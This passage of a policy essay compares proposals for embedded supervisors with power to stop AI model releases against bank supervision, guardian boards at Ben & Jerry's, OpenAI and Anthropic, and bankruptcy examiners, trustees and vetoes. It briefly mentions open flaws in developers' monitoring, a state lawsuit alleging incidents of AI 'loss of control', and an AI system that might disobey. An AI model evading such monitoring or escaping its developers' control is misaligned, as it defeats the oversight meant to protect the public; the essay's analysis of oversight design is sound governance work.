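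The best evidence that supervision changes what banks do comes from 1983, when the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move, and for a time the office carried out far fewer examinations, although the rules for the institutions stayed the same. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, two economists at the Federal Reserve, used the move as a natural experiment and compared the affected institutions with others whose supervisors had stayed in place.

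They found that the less supervised institutions took more risk, growing faster and investing more in risky property, and later failed more often and at greater cost. The main difficulty is that the region depended on oil and suffered badly when the price collapsed later in the decade, so the comparison has to separate the effect of the move from that of the local economy. Even so, the evidence is unusually good. Supervisors normally pay most attention to troubled banks, which makes supervision appear to be linked with failure, but here supervision fell because of the move.

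For AI developers, the experiment suggests that rules alone will not replace people who visit and ask questions. It is weaker evidence about evaluators who have no powers, because the missing examiners in Texas belonged to a system that could issue orders. The study does not separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being watched by someone who can punish.

### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

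The failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 shows that supervisors can have access and powers and still not prevent a collapse. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had worried about the bank for years. According to its own later report, it carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that required action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risk. It used many of its powers but never the most severe. Depositors eventually lost confidence, and the authorities arranged a sale to UBS over a weekend.

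FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger tools, including the power to fine banks and clearer rules on which senior manager is responsible for what. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude instead that supervisors must use the powers they have. Both can be right, because FINMA had strong measures for a bank close to failure but weaker ones for a bank that kept promising to improve, so it lacked a convincing next step for most of the bank's decline.

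Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they identified. For instance, they had noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but were still preparing to downgrade its rating for them when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and the bank collapsed.

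Lack of access wasn't the main problem in either case. The supervisors had information that most of the public didn't, but they responded with further findings while the bank carried on. A supervisor at an AI developer would probably be even more tempted to do the same. Stopping the release of a profitable model would be costly, visible and open to challenge, and the evidence of danger would usually be incomplete. Reviewing supervisors' decisions not to act would help, because they would have to justify waiting. Fixed triggers would also help. If a contract required a stop whenever a critical flaw in monitoring stayed open for, say, 14 days, a supervisor wouldn't need the courage to order one and would have to explain any exception.

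### A contract or a statute

Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract, because a developer can sign one without waiting for a legislature. Companies often make similar promises to lenders, such as not selling major assets without the lender's consent. But a lender can demand its money back if the company breaks its promise, while a supervisor has no loan to recall. The supervisor could sue, but it would have lost no money, so damages would mean little if the developer released the model before the hearing. The contract would need to let the supervisor get an immediate court order and protect its staff from being sued for the cost of a stop they imposed in good faith.

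A developer could also leave. The authors concede that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Existing evaluations are easy to leave. Charnock and colleagues mention reassuring nervous companies with clauses that let them withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges in a footnote that participating companies could drop out silently at any time. Such terms may be tolerable for a first experiment, but a veto would be worthless if the developer could leave to avoid it.

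The contract could address some of this by requiring a year's notice, keeping any existing stop in force during that year, and obliging the supervisor to announce the withdrawal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. They see an encouraging precedent in the New York clearing house, through which the city's banks settled payments before the US had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member bank, the clearing house inspected it and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a failing bank. However, banks needed the clearing house for their daily business. An AI developer that left its supervisor would lose nothing comparable unless investors and cloud providers stopped doing business with it, and many of them profit from faster development.

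A statute solves the problem of withdrawal more directly. If a developer needs a licence to train or release its most capable models, it can't dismiss the supervisor and carry on. It could move abroad, but it would have to take its staff and data centres with it, and the law could still bar it from selling to customers at home. A statute can also compel access and punish evasion. The authors accept that durable oversight will require a statute, and see the contract as a way to build expertise while lawmakers write it.

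Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has endorsed a legal stop power too. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk, and compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Amodei therefore accepts that someone outside Anthropic should be able to stop it, but three months after his June proposal he gave the outsiders he invited in no such power. He may think only a government should hold that power, but no American AI law yet gives it to a government.

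The statutory route also has weaknesses. A law may take years to pass, it applies only within one country or market, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI may appoint lenient supervisors or restrain strict ones. A contract signed by several developers could survive a change of government more easily. It is probably best to start with a contract written so that a later law can adopt its supervisors, list of stops and appeal procedure, as happened with the clearing house's work.

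### Capture and trade secrets

Supervisors who work inside a company may come to see things its way or hope for a job there. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing whether a company has captured its supervisor by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from the energy company Enron and signed its misleading accounts before both collapsed. An experiment with auditors of Indian factories gives firmer evidence that payment by the audited company distorts reports.

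Pooled funding addresses the influence of pay on supervisors, but not the influence of friendships or career prospects. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised, and the proposal includes a similar cooling-off period. Such a rule may be harder to apply in AI safety, where few people have the necessary skills. METR, for instance, began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was later a trustee at Anthropic and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. None of this implies misconduct, but a rule strict enough to separate supervisors fully from developers might leave hardly anyone to hire. Rotating staff between companies, another common remedy for capture, would make the developers' other fear worse.

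The fear is that an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could pass this on to a rival, even unintentionally. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. At Anthropic, the six METR employees already work apart from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

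The concern is legitimate. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the incident is also a reason to bring evaluators inside, where they can use the company's secured machines instead of receiving confidential material over the internet. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator under a strict cooling-off period may be less of a risk than an employee, who can often go straight to a competitor. Having company staff watch the evaluators is the worst of the proposed remedies, because employees are unlikely to criticise management to an evaluator while a colleague is listening. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews for its assessments.

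Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment and lawsuits. Courts can order a company to hand over what an outsider has written about it, as a federal court did with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. OpenAI has particular reason to consider this risk because California sued it in November 2026 over what the attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators notify the company of any demand for their records and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. They also say that developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, since an assessment that could never reveal misconduct would give the public no assurance.

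### Who is responsible for a release the supervisor allowed

Unlike an evaluator without a veto, a supervisor can't say after a disaster that it had no power to prevent it. The developer could point out that the supervisor had seen everything and raised no objection, and directors sued over failed oversight might cite this as proof of their good faith. Managers might also take fewer precautions if they expected the supervisor to catch their mistakes.

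Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the decision in the company's hands. Every important decision would have a named owner at the company, who would record the evidence, who had objected and why the company was going ahead before acting. The supervisor could block the decision but would never approve it, so the owner would remain responsible even if the supervisor stayed silent. The supervisor would answer separately for choosing not to intervene.

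This division is clear on paper but would be harder to maintain after a serious accident, when everyone involved would have a reason to blame someone else. A supervisor worried about its reputation might also block too much, because the public would remember a catastrophe it allowed but would rarely learn that a model it blocked had been safe. Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, not how it turned out. They would have to apply the same standard to stops that proved unnecessary, or supervisors would learn that always saying no is safest for them.

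## The objection that guardians answer to nobody

People with the power to stop a company can also misuse that power. Fried and Reiter (2026) raise this objection to the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Jesse Fried is the Harvard law professor who said Anthropic's listing had watered down its trust, and Idan Reiter is a doctoral candidate at Harvard. They use the word "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' profits.

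Investors can replace the directors they elect and usually pay them partly in shares. Guardians have neither incentive to do their job well. Companies can't tie guardians' bonuses to how much they benefit humanity, because nobody can measure that. Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, since founders, investors and employees with shares will all push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen but think guardians may also do too much. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended.

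In this argument, guardians are accountable only if investors can replace them. Attorneys general can still take a charity's directors to court, though Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will or the means to supervise OpenAI well.

They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors in Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had no formal way to remove the guardians, and both companies went through a public crisis. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

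### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board. Independent directors held nine of the 11 seats. They elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever filled the other two seats.

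The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of everything else, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff.

For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. By its own account, the board won at least once, in 2008, when it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

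The peace ended with a dispute over Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His licence also covered territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and around 2014 activists began pressing the board to end sales there. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a strong interest in the issue. In 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while he sold in the rest of the country.

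On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement added that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had insisted on that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The 2000 agreement listed 11 priorities, such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in cows, and the company's articles described its mission as "nonpartisan". But the same sentence in the articles also includes eliminating injustice in "international communities", which the directors could fairly cite in their defence. Wording this loose lets guardians decide for themselves what their mission is, which supports Fried and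 Reiter's general point.

The announcement was expensive for Unilever. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held shares worth $111 million. The company quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The board can't have caused all of this, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time and later failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK. Its chief executive announced his departure in September 2022, after the failed bid and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz on Unilever's board.

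Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the Israeli business to him, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. His licence had been due to expire in six months, but he now owned the business permanently. The board sued Unilever in July, after the sale had closed. Its power over the trademark did not prevent the sale, because Unilever controlled the assets and could complete the deal before a judge heard the objection.

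The board did win concessions when it settled its lawsuit in December 2022. Under the settlement, as later amended, Unilever agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian growers or on direct support for them. It also agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected her first choices. The board sued again that November, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements about Israel.

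By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, so only the owner's two appointees were left. Magnum reportedly plans to appoint a new independent chair, who will choose the other independent directors.

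In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the bylaw changes. If the changes stand, Ben & Jerry's guardians were never as secure as Fried and Reiter's account suggests, because the owner could remove them by rewriting the rules on who may serve.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial company. The directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI warned investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

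On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave few details. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the commercial company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, learned of the decision moments before the public did.

Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November the board replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

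On 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Two days later the board gave in. Altman became chief executive again, D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

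The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

If this is right, the episode is a less clear example of guardians pursuing a safety mission. Fried and Reiter rely on press reports that safety was at least part of the motive, and accept that the directors may have had other reasons. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who don't believe the chief executive can't oversee safety either. WilmerHale was also working for the board that had replaced the one under review.

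### Why a valid legal power failed

No court set the dismissal aside. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors were a majority of the four who remained and could lawfully have refused to resign. But they could not make anyone work for Altman's successor, or make Microsoft keep supporting a company whose staff had left. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. The employees also held valuable shares, as Time pointed out, so many of them would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed.

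In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, calls this kind of influence informal control and finds several sources of it. Investors who pay in instalments can withhold the next one, and a large technology company can withhold computing power. A founder can threaten to leave, and may take the company's best people along.

Weiss uses an example to show that even guardians who care only about society will sometimes give in. Suppose a startup's first product lacks a safety feature that would add 10 to its net value to society. The startup's investor threatens to cut off funding and close the company unless it releases the product immediately. Closing the company is worth zero to society.

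| Product's value without the feature | Value with the feature | What guardians do if left alone | What they do under the threat | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

When the product is worth 5 even without the feature, good guardians give in, because a somewhat risky product is better for society than none. Only guardians who would rather close the company than accept any avoidable risk would hold out. Weiss thinks they would also do harm, because they would block products whose benefits outweigh their risks.

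OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position than the guardians in this example, where closing the company at least ends the project. In 2023 Altman and most of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit board overseeing them. The director who said that OpenAI's destruction might serve the mission described the board's legal duties correctly, but destroying OpenAI probably would not have made AI safer.

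The board also made avoidable mistakes. It had not prepared Microsoft or the staff, it explained little, and the interim chief executive it chose wanted Altman back. Dismissing a chief executive is an especially difficult use of power because the whole company has to accept a new leader at once. If a board blocks one release, employees keep their jobs, their leader and probably most of the value of their shares. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since obtained delays to models, according to its chair's testimony, and there was no known revolt, though a board that repeatedly blocked releases might still provoke one.

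### Whether guardians are good judges

Weiss has a second criticism, which would apply even if guardians had all the practical power they needed. Managers can harm the public because their interests conflict with the public's, or because they misjudge a risk. Taking away guardians' financial stake reduces the conflict but doesn't improve their judgement. Founders who have worked on a technology for years usually understand it better than directors who attend meetings. Guardians may even block a safe product because they suspect that a founder's correct assurances are self-serving.

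How much this matters depends on the product. Losing control of an AI system that aims nuclear missiles would obviously be catastrophic, so the difficult question is the technical one of how likely the system is to disobey. Weiss contrasts this system with a program that picks music for its users. The program may be simple to understand, but judging its effect on a country's culture takes a different kind of expertise.

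Founders' advantage in knowledge is greatest in a young company whose product exists mostly in their heads. At a frontier developer with thousands of employees, the chief executive also relies on other people's reports, and directors with their own technical staff could study the same test results. Weiss's point is therefore a good argument for giving guardians such staff, which OpenAI's committee seems to lack. It is a much weaker argument for leaving the decision to founders, because knowing more is little help if they also have billions of dollars at stake.

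### Letting investors remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter prefer what they call a kill switch, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians. Anthropic created one with its trust. Guardians who know that investors can dismiss them should avoid doing anything unreasonable. Fried told Gioino that they can push the company in a direction but "can't go too far". In a shorter account of their paper, Fried and Reiter expect any future company that installs guardians to include such a switch. Fried accepts that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's switch.

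The obvious reply is that an override weakens guardians most when profit and safety conflict most. Investors won't organise a vote over a cheap precaution, but they might over one that costs billions. Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they doubt that most investors would strongly oppose guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger. Even investors who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

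This is reassuring only if everyone can see the danger. The evidence before a release will usually be incomplete, and guardians may sincerely be more worried than investors. An override lets investors settle that disagreement, although they have a large financial interest in the answer. Guardians who expect to be overridden may not object at all.

An override also makes guardians answerable to the people whose demands they are supposed to resist, which does nothing for the public. A charter could instead let a court remove guardians for acting in bad faith or exceeding their mandate, but not for caution that costs the company money. This would have suited the Ben & Jerry's dispute, where the two sides disagreed about what the mandate covered.

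Neither crisis shows how well a shareholder override would work. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so any override would have let it dismiss the independent directors whenever it liked, making its promise in 2000 worthless. At OpenAI, an override might have let investors restore Altman on the first day instead of the fifth, which would have spared the company some turmoil, but the board would have lost either way.

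Fried and Reiter also expected share sales to dilute Anthropic's founders and make it harder for them to protect the trust from other investors. Instead, the listing gave the founders a lasting majority of the general vote, which may or may not count towards an override.

### How much two failures prove

The boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's both chose their own members and had an open-ended mission. Each announced a decision that the company's investors strongly opposed, and needed other people's cooperation to carry it out. But OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the business, while those at Ben & Jerry's had a few narrow powers. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was also about politics, not a dangerous product. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too few.

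The claim that guardians achieved the opposite of their mission depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zinger would probably have gone on selling ice cream under his licence. The board's decision led to him owning the business, which was worse from the board's point of view. But the decision also won money for Palestinian growers. Altman, too, would have stayed in charge if the directors had not dismissed him.

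OpenAI's directors lost their seats, and the company later lost some of its more safety-minded researchers. Murati and Sutskever left to start competing companies, and Jan Leike, who resigned from a senior safety role in May 2024, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Time reported. Some of them might have left anyway. The board put investors' money at risk but did them no lasting financial harm. The company was worth more than $80 billion at the time of the dismissal and about $500 billion two years later.

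Counting crises also makes guardians look worse than they are, because their successes usually get little public attention. If the directors did save the Waterbury factory, they did so without a public fight. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's delayed models only through a lawsuit.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Fried and Reiter's. Both boards had a legal right to decide, but too little control over what happened next. Ben & Jerry's directors needed a rule that Unilever could not complete a sale of the brand until a court had heard their objection. OpenAI's directors needed a willing successor, a public explanation, and funding that did not depend on Microsoft. Both cases are reasons to give guardians more support, but guardians with more support can also do more damage. The stronger the support, the more important it is to limit their power to a short list of actions and to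 have someone independent quickly review each use of it.

A company's charter can't stop its staff from leaving for a rival that has no guardians. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that guardians at one or two developers will do little good if other companies take up the projects those developers abandon. In a 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley concluded from losing their seats that self-regulation would be unenforceable without external oversight. If a regulator had been able to halt dangerous models at any developer, OpenAI's staff could still have moved to Microsoft, but the regulator could have halted any dangerous models they built there.

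## What insolvency law shows about trustees, examiners and vetoes

Insolvency law applies to companies that cannot pay their debts, and the managers of such companies can take risks at other people's expense. Courts have dealt with this problem for more than a century. Judges have long used outsiders to investigate or replace these managers, and they have had to decide when a promised veto is binding.

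Suppose a company owes $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If it closes now, its creditors get $90 million and its shareholders get nothing. Its managers could instead make a bet that is equally likely to raise the assets to $120 million or cut them to $40 million. The bet would lose $10 million on average, but the shareholders would get $20 million if it succeeded and be no worse off if it failed. The creditors' average recovery would fall to $70 million. Managers who answer to shareholders may well take the bet.

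A frontier developer can face a similar temptation even while it is solvent. If a release could cause more harm than the company could pay for, shareholders would keep the profits from a success, and the public would bear whatever losses the company couldn't cover. The courts and scholars who shaped insolvency law were concerned with debt, not AI, and Rosenbacke and colleagues modelled their AI proposal on bank supervision. The parallels between insolvent companies and AI developers are therefore inferences from the law, not conclusions that any of them reached.

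Managers can also shift losses to creditors without gambling. *Corporate Governance and Bargaining in the Shadow of Bankruptcy* (da Silva, Ellias and colleagues, 2024) reprints an article by the law professor Jared Ellias and the bankruptcy lawyer Robert Stark about the retailer PetSmart. PetSmart owed about $9 billion and its bonds traded at steep discounts, but its board paid about $900 million to shareholders and put another $750 million into a subsidiary that did not owe the debt.

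Ellias and Stark partly blame a 2007 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court limited directors' duties to creditors, reasoning that lenders can protect themselves by contract. Stark has represented creditors in several of the cases the article describes, so he is hardly neutral about the ruling. Whatever its merits for banks, the court's reasoning doesn't work for the public. As Anthropic argued when it created its trust, the public can't bargain with an AI developer.

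### Managers who stay and report

When an American company enters Chapter 11, the bankruptcy procedure for reorganising a business, its managers usually stay in charge. Congress chose this arrangement in 1978 because it expected that keeping managers would preserve more value than automatically replacing them, according to *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2026). The managers file monthly reports on income, spending and cash, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. They also need the court's permission for transactions outside the ordinary course of business, such as selling a division. Requiring permission is a stronger safeguard than requiring reports because the judge hears objections before the deal goes through.

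In a bankruptcy, creditors get their own investigator. The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that monitors bankruptcy cases but does not run companies, appoints a committee of unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets. Ellis and Yeh explain in *A Better Guard for the Henhouse* that the committee can investigate the company's conduct with its own lawyers, and that the bankrupt company's estate pays them. No AI law requires a developer to fund its critics in this way. The committee's weakness is that it normally needs the court's permission to sue on the company's behalf. To get permission, it often has to show that management's refusal to sue was unjustifiable.

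Accurate reports depend on good records. When the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in November 2022, its main owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, handed control to John Ray, an experienced manager of failed companies. The Third Circuit's *FTX Trading, Ltd. v. Vara* (2024) recounts that Ray found no accurate list of FTX's bank accounts and learned that supervisors had approved payments by replying with emojis in an online chat. He could not determine how much cash the companies had held when they filed for bankruptcy. An AI developer that did not know where its agents were running would have similar difficulty producing an accurate incident report, even if its managers were honest.

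### The FTX examiner

An examiner investigates a bankrupt company without running it. Under section 1104(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, the US Trustee or any interested party can request an examiner if no trustee has taken over. The court must appoint one if doing so would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate, or if the company has more than $5 million in fixed unsecured debts, not counting taxes, bills for goods and services, or money owed to insiders.

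Some courts in Delaware and New York had treated appointing an examiner as optional even above the $5 million debt threshold, because an examiner costs money and may repeat other people's work (Mintz, 2024). The US Trustee requested an examiner for FTX within weeks of its bankruptcy filing. The company and the creditors' committee objected, and the bankruptcy judge sided with them, partly because he considered Ray completely independent of the old managers.

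On 19 January 2024, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, reversed the decision. Under the statute, the court "shall" order the appointment of an examiner to conduct such an investigation "as is appropriate". The judges held that "shall" makes the appointment mandatory, but that "as is appropriate" lets the bankruptcy court set the investigation's scope, length and cost. A reluctant judge can still keep the investigation narrow.

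The court also explained why Ray's own inquiries could not replace an examiner's. An examiner cannot be a creditor, shareholder or insider, or have worked for the company as a director, officer or employee in the two years before the filing. Examiners answer only to the court and must publish their findings. They cannot later serve as the company's trustee or the trustee's lawyer, so they can't profit from what they discover. This independence mattered at FTX because the company's main bankruptcy lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, had also advised it before the collapse. Temple Law School's *Third Circuit Rules Examiner Mandatory in FTX Bankruptcy* (2024) names the firm's possible conflicts as a notable subject for the examiner, who largely cleared the firm in a report that May.

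An examiner with access to internal documents can find things that no company would put in a filing. At the casino company Caesars, the private equity owner had moved some of the best assets out of creditors' reach, and a court-appointed examiner concluded that this was a fraudulent transfer. His report quoted an internal presentation in which the owner's employees justified the move as adding to their "war chest" for a fight with creditors.

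But examiners are rare. A government lawyer told the Third Circuit that the US Trustee had requested fewer than ten in the 2022 fiscal year. Appointing one can also be slow. The appeal over whether FTX should have an examiner ended 14 months after the company filed for bankruptcy. The delay mattered less there because the exchange had already collapsed, but an AI developer could release several models in that time.

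### Replacing the managers

A court can also appoint a bankruptcy trustee, who takes over the company. The grounds in section 1104(a) include fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement by the current managers. Even without wrongdoing, the court can appoint a trustee if doing so is in the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 1104* summarises a Nebraska case from July 2025, in which the court cited gross misconduct and mismanagement, and an Illinois case in which a vineyard's creditors had simply lost confidence in its managers. Under section 1105, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Termination of trustee's appointment*, the court can return the company to its managers at any time before it approves a reorganisation plan.

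*Bankruptcy Examiners in Leveraged Buyouts* (1992) describes how courts treat a trustee as an extraordinary remedy and a drain on the company's assets. Congress had once made independent trustees mandatory in large reorganisations, in 1938, because insiders had controlled the earlier procedure. Robert Miller, a law professor at the University of South Dakota, argues in *What History Tells Us About the Value of Bankruptcy Directors*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that this reform went too far. The trustees lacked industry experience, cases dragged on, and creditors recovered little.

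A trustee at a frontier developer would probably have the same problem, only worse. Few people are able to run such a company, and most of them have worked for one or own shares in one. An inexperienced trustee would have to either stop nearly everything or rely on the staff whose judgement was in question. The example of 1938 is a good reason to reserve full takeover for proven misconduct and give outsiders narrower powers in other cases.

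### The British monitor

Since 2020, British law has provided for a monitor with narrower powers. A company in financial difficulty can obtain a moratorium, initially for 20 business days, during which most creditors cannot enforce older debts. The directors keep running the company while the monitor oversees it. The monitor must be a licensed insolvency practitioner and must consider a rescue likely at the outset.

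During the moratorium the company needs the monitor's consent to sell property outside the ordinary course of business, pledge assets to a lender, or pay off more than a small amount of the suspended debts. The monitor may consent only if the transaction will support the company's rescue. Monitors are officers of the court and can ask it for directions. Creditors, shareholders and directors can challenge a monitor's decisions in court.

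The monitor's power also extends beyond single transactions. If the directors withhold necessary information, or a rescue no longer looks likely, the monitor must end the moratorium, and creditors can then pursue the company again. This gives directors a strong reason to cooperate. An embedded supervisor at an AI developer could have similar power over managers if the law gave supervised companies a benefit that the supervisor could withdraw.

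In other respects the monitor is weaker than the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. The directors choose the monitor and the company pays. Monitors may rely on what the company tells them unless they have reason to doubt it. If the company sells property without consent, it commits an offence but the sale remains valid. Keeping the sale valid protects innocent buyers, but a similar rule for AI would punish the managers and leave the model on the market.

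### When a veto fails

Lenders often want a right to block a company's bankruptcy filing, because a filing stops them from seizing their collateral. General Growth Properties, one of America's largest owners of shopping centres, held many of its properties through separate subsidiaries with separate mortgages. To reassure lenders, subsidiaries had independent managers who had to consent to any bankruptcy filing.

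In April 2009 the group filed for bankruptcy anyway, along with many of its subsidiaries, though a number of the subsidiaries' properties were healthy. Shortly beforehand, it had replaced many of the independent managers with people experienced in restructuring, who voted for the filing. Some of the old managers learned only afterwards that they had been replaced.

Several lenders asked the bankruptcy court in New York to dismiss the cases as filed in bad faith, but Judge Allan Gropper refused. The subsidiaries' documents let their owner replace the managers. They also gave the managers duties like those of corporate directors, who must consider the shareholders when a company is solvent. He wrote that lenders were mistaken if they had expected independent managers to vote against any filing just because a lender wanted them to.

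The lenders' veto failed because the company could change who held it. Many lenders have since demanded notice before a borrower replaces an independent manager. The rules on who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are therefore as important as the committee's power to halt a release. The foundation must notify California's attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority, but that duty might not cover replacing a stubborn member. Anthropic's founders can't remove the trust's three directors, so those directors are more secure in their positions than General Growth's managers were, though they have no veto.

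The judge's point about duties also applies to AI developers. Someone who holds a veto as a director must consider whatever the law requires directors to consider. At OpenAI, the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions helps prevent the conflict that General Growth's managers faced.

Two later cases concerned vetoes that the company could not remove by replacing the people who held them. Intervention Energy, an oil and gas producer, broke the terms of a loan. As part of a deal to waive the default, it gave the lender one of its more than 22 million ownership units and changed its rules to require every owner's consent for a bankruptcy filing. It later filed without the lender's consent, and in 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court held the restriction void. The lender owed the company no fiduciary duty and had acquired its unit only to block a filing, and federal policy does not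 let a company sign away its access to bankruptcy in this way.

A subsidiary of the Australian bank Macquarie paid $15 million for preferred shares in Franchise Services of North America, a car rental company. The shares carried a right to block a bankruptcy filing. Macquarie also claimed that the company owed it about $3 million in fees. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the veto. It held that a genuine shareholder may use its votes to prevent a filing even if it is also a creditor, and that a minority shareholder without actual control owes the company no fiduciary duty under Delaware law.

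A charter provision that let mission trustees block model releases should not fail for the reason the lender's veto failed in *Intervention Energy*. Like that lender, the trustees hold a token share for the power attached to it. But the lender's veto failed because it took away a protection that federal law gives to companies in debt, and no federal law gives a developer a comparable right to release a model. A provision that let trustees block the developer's own bankruptcy would be much less secure.

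### Directors appointed for a bankruptcy

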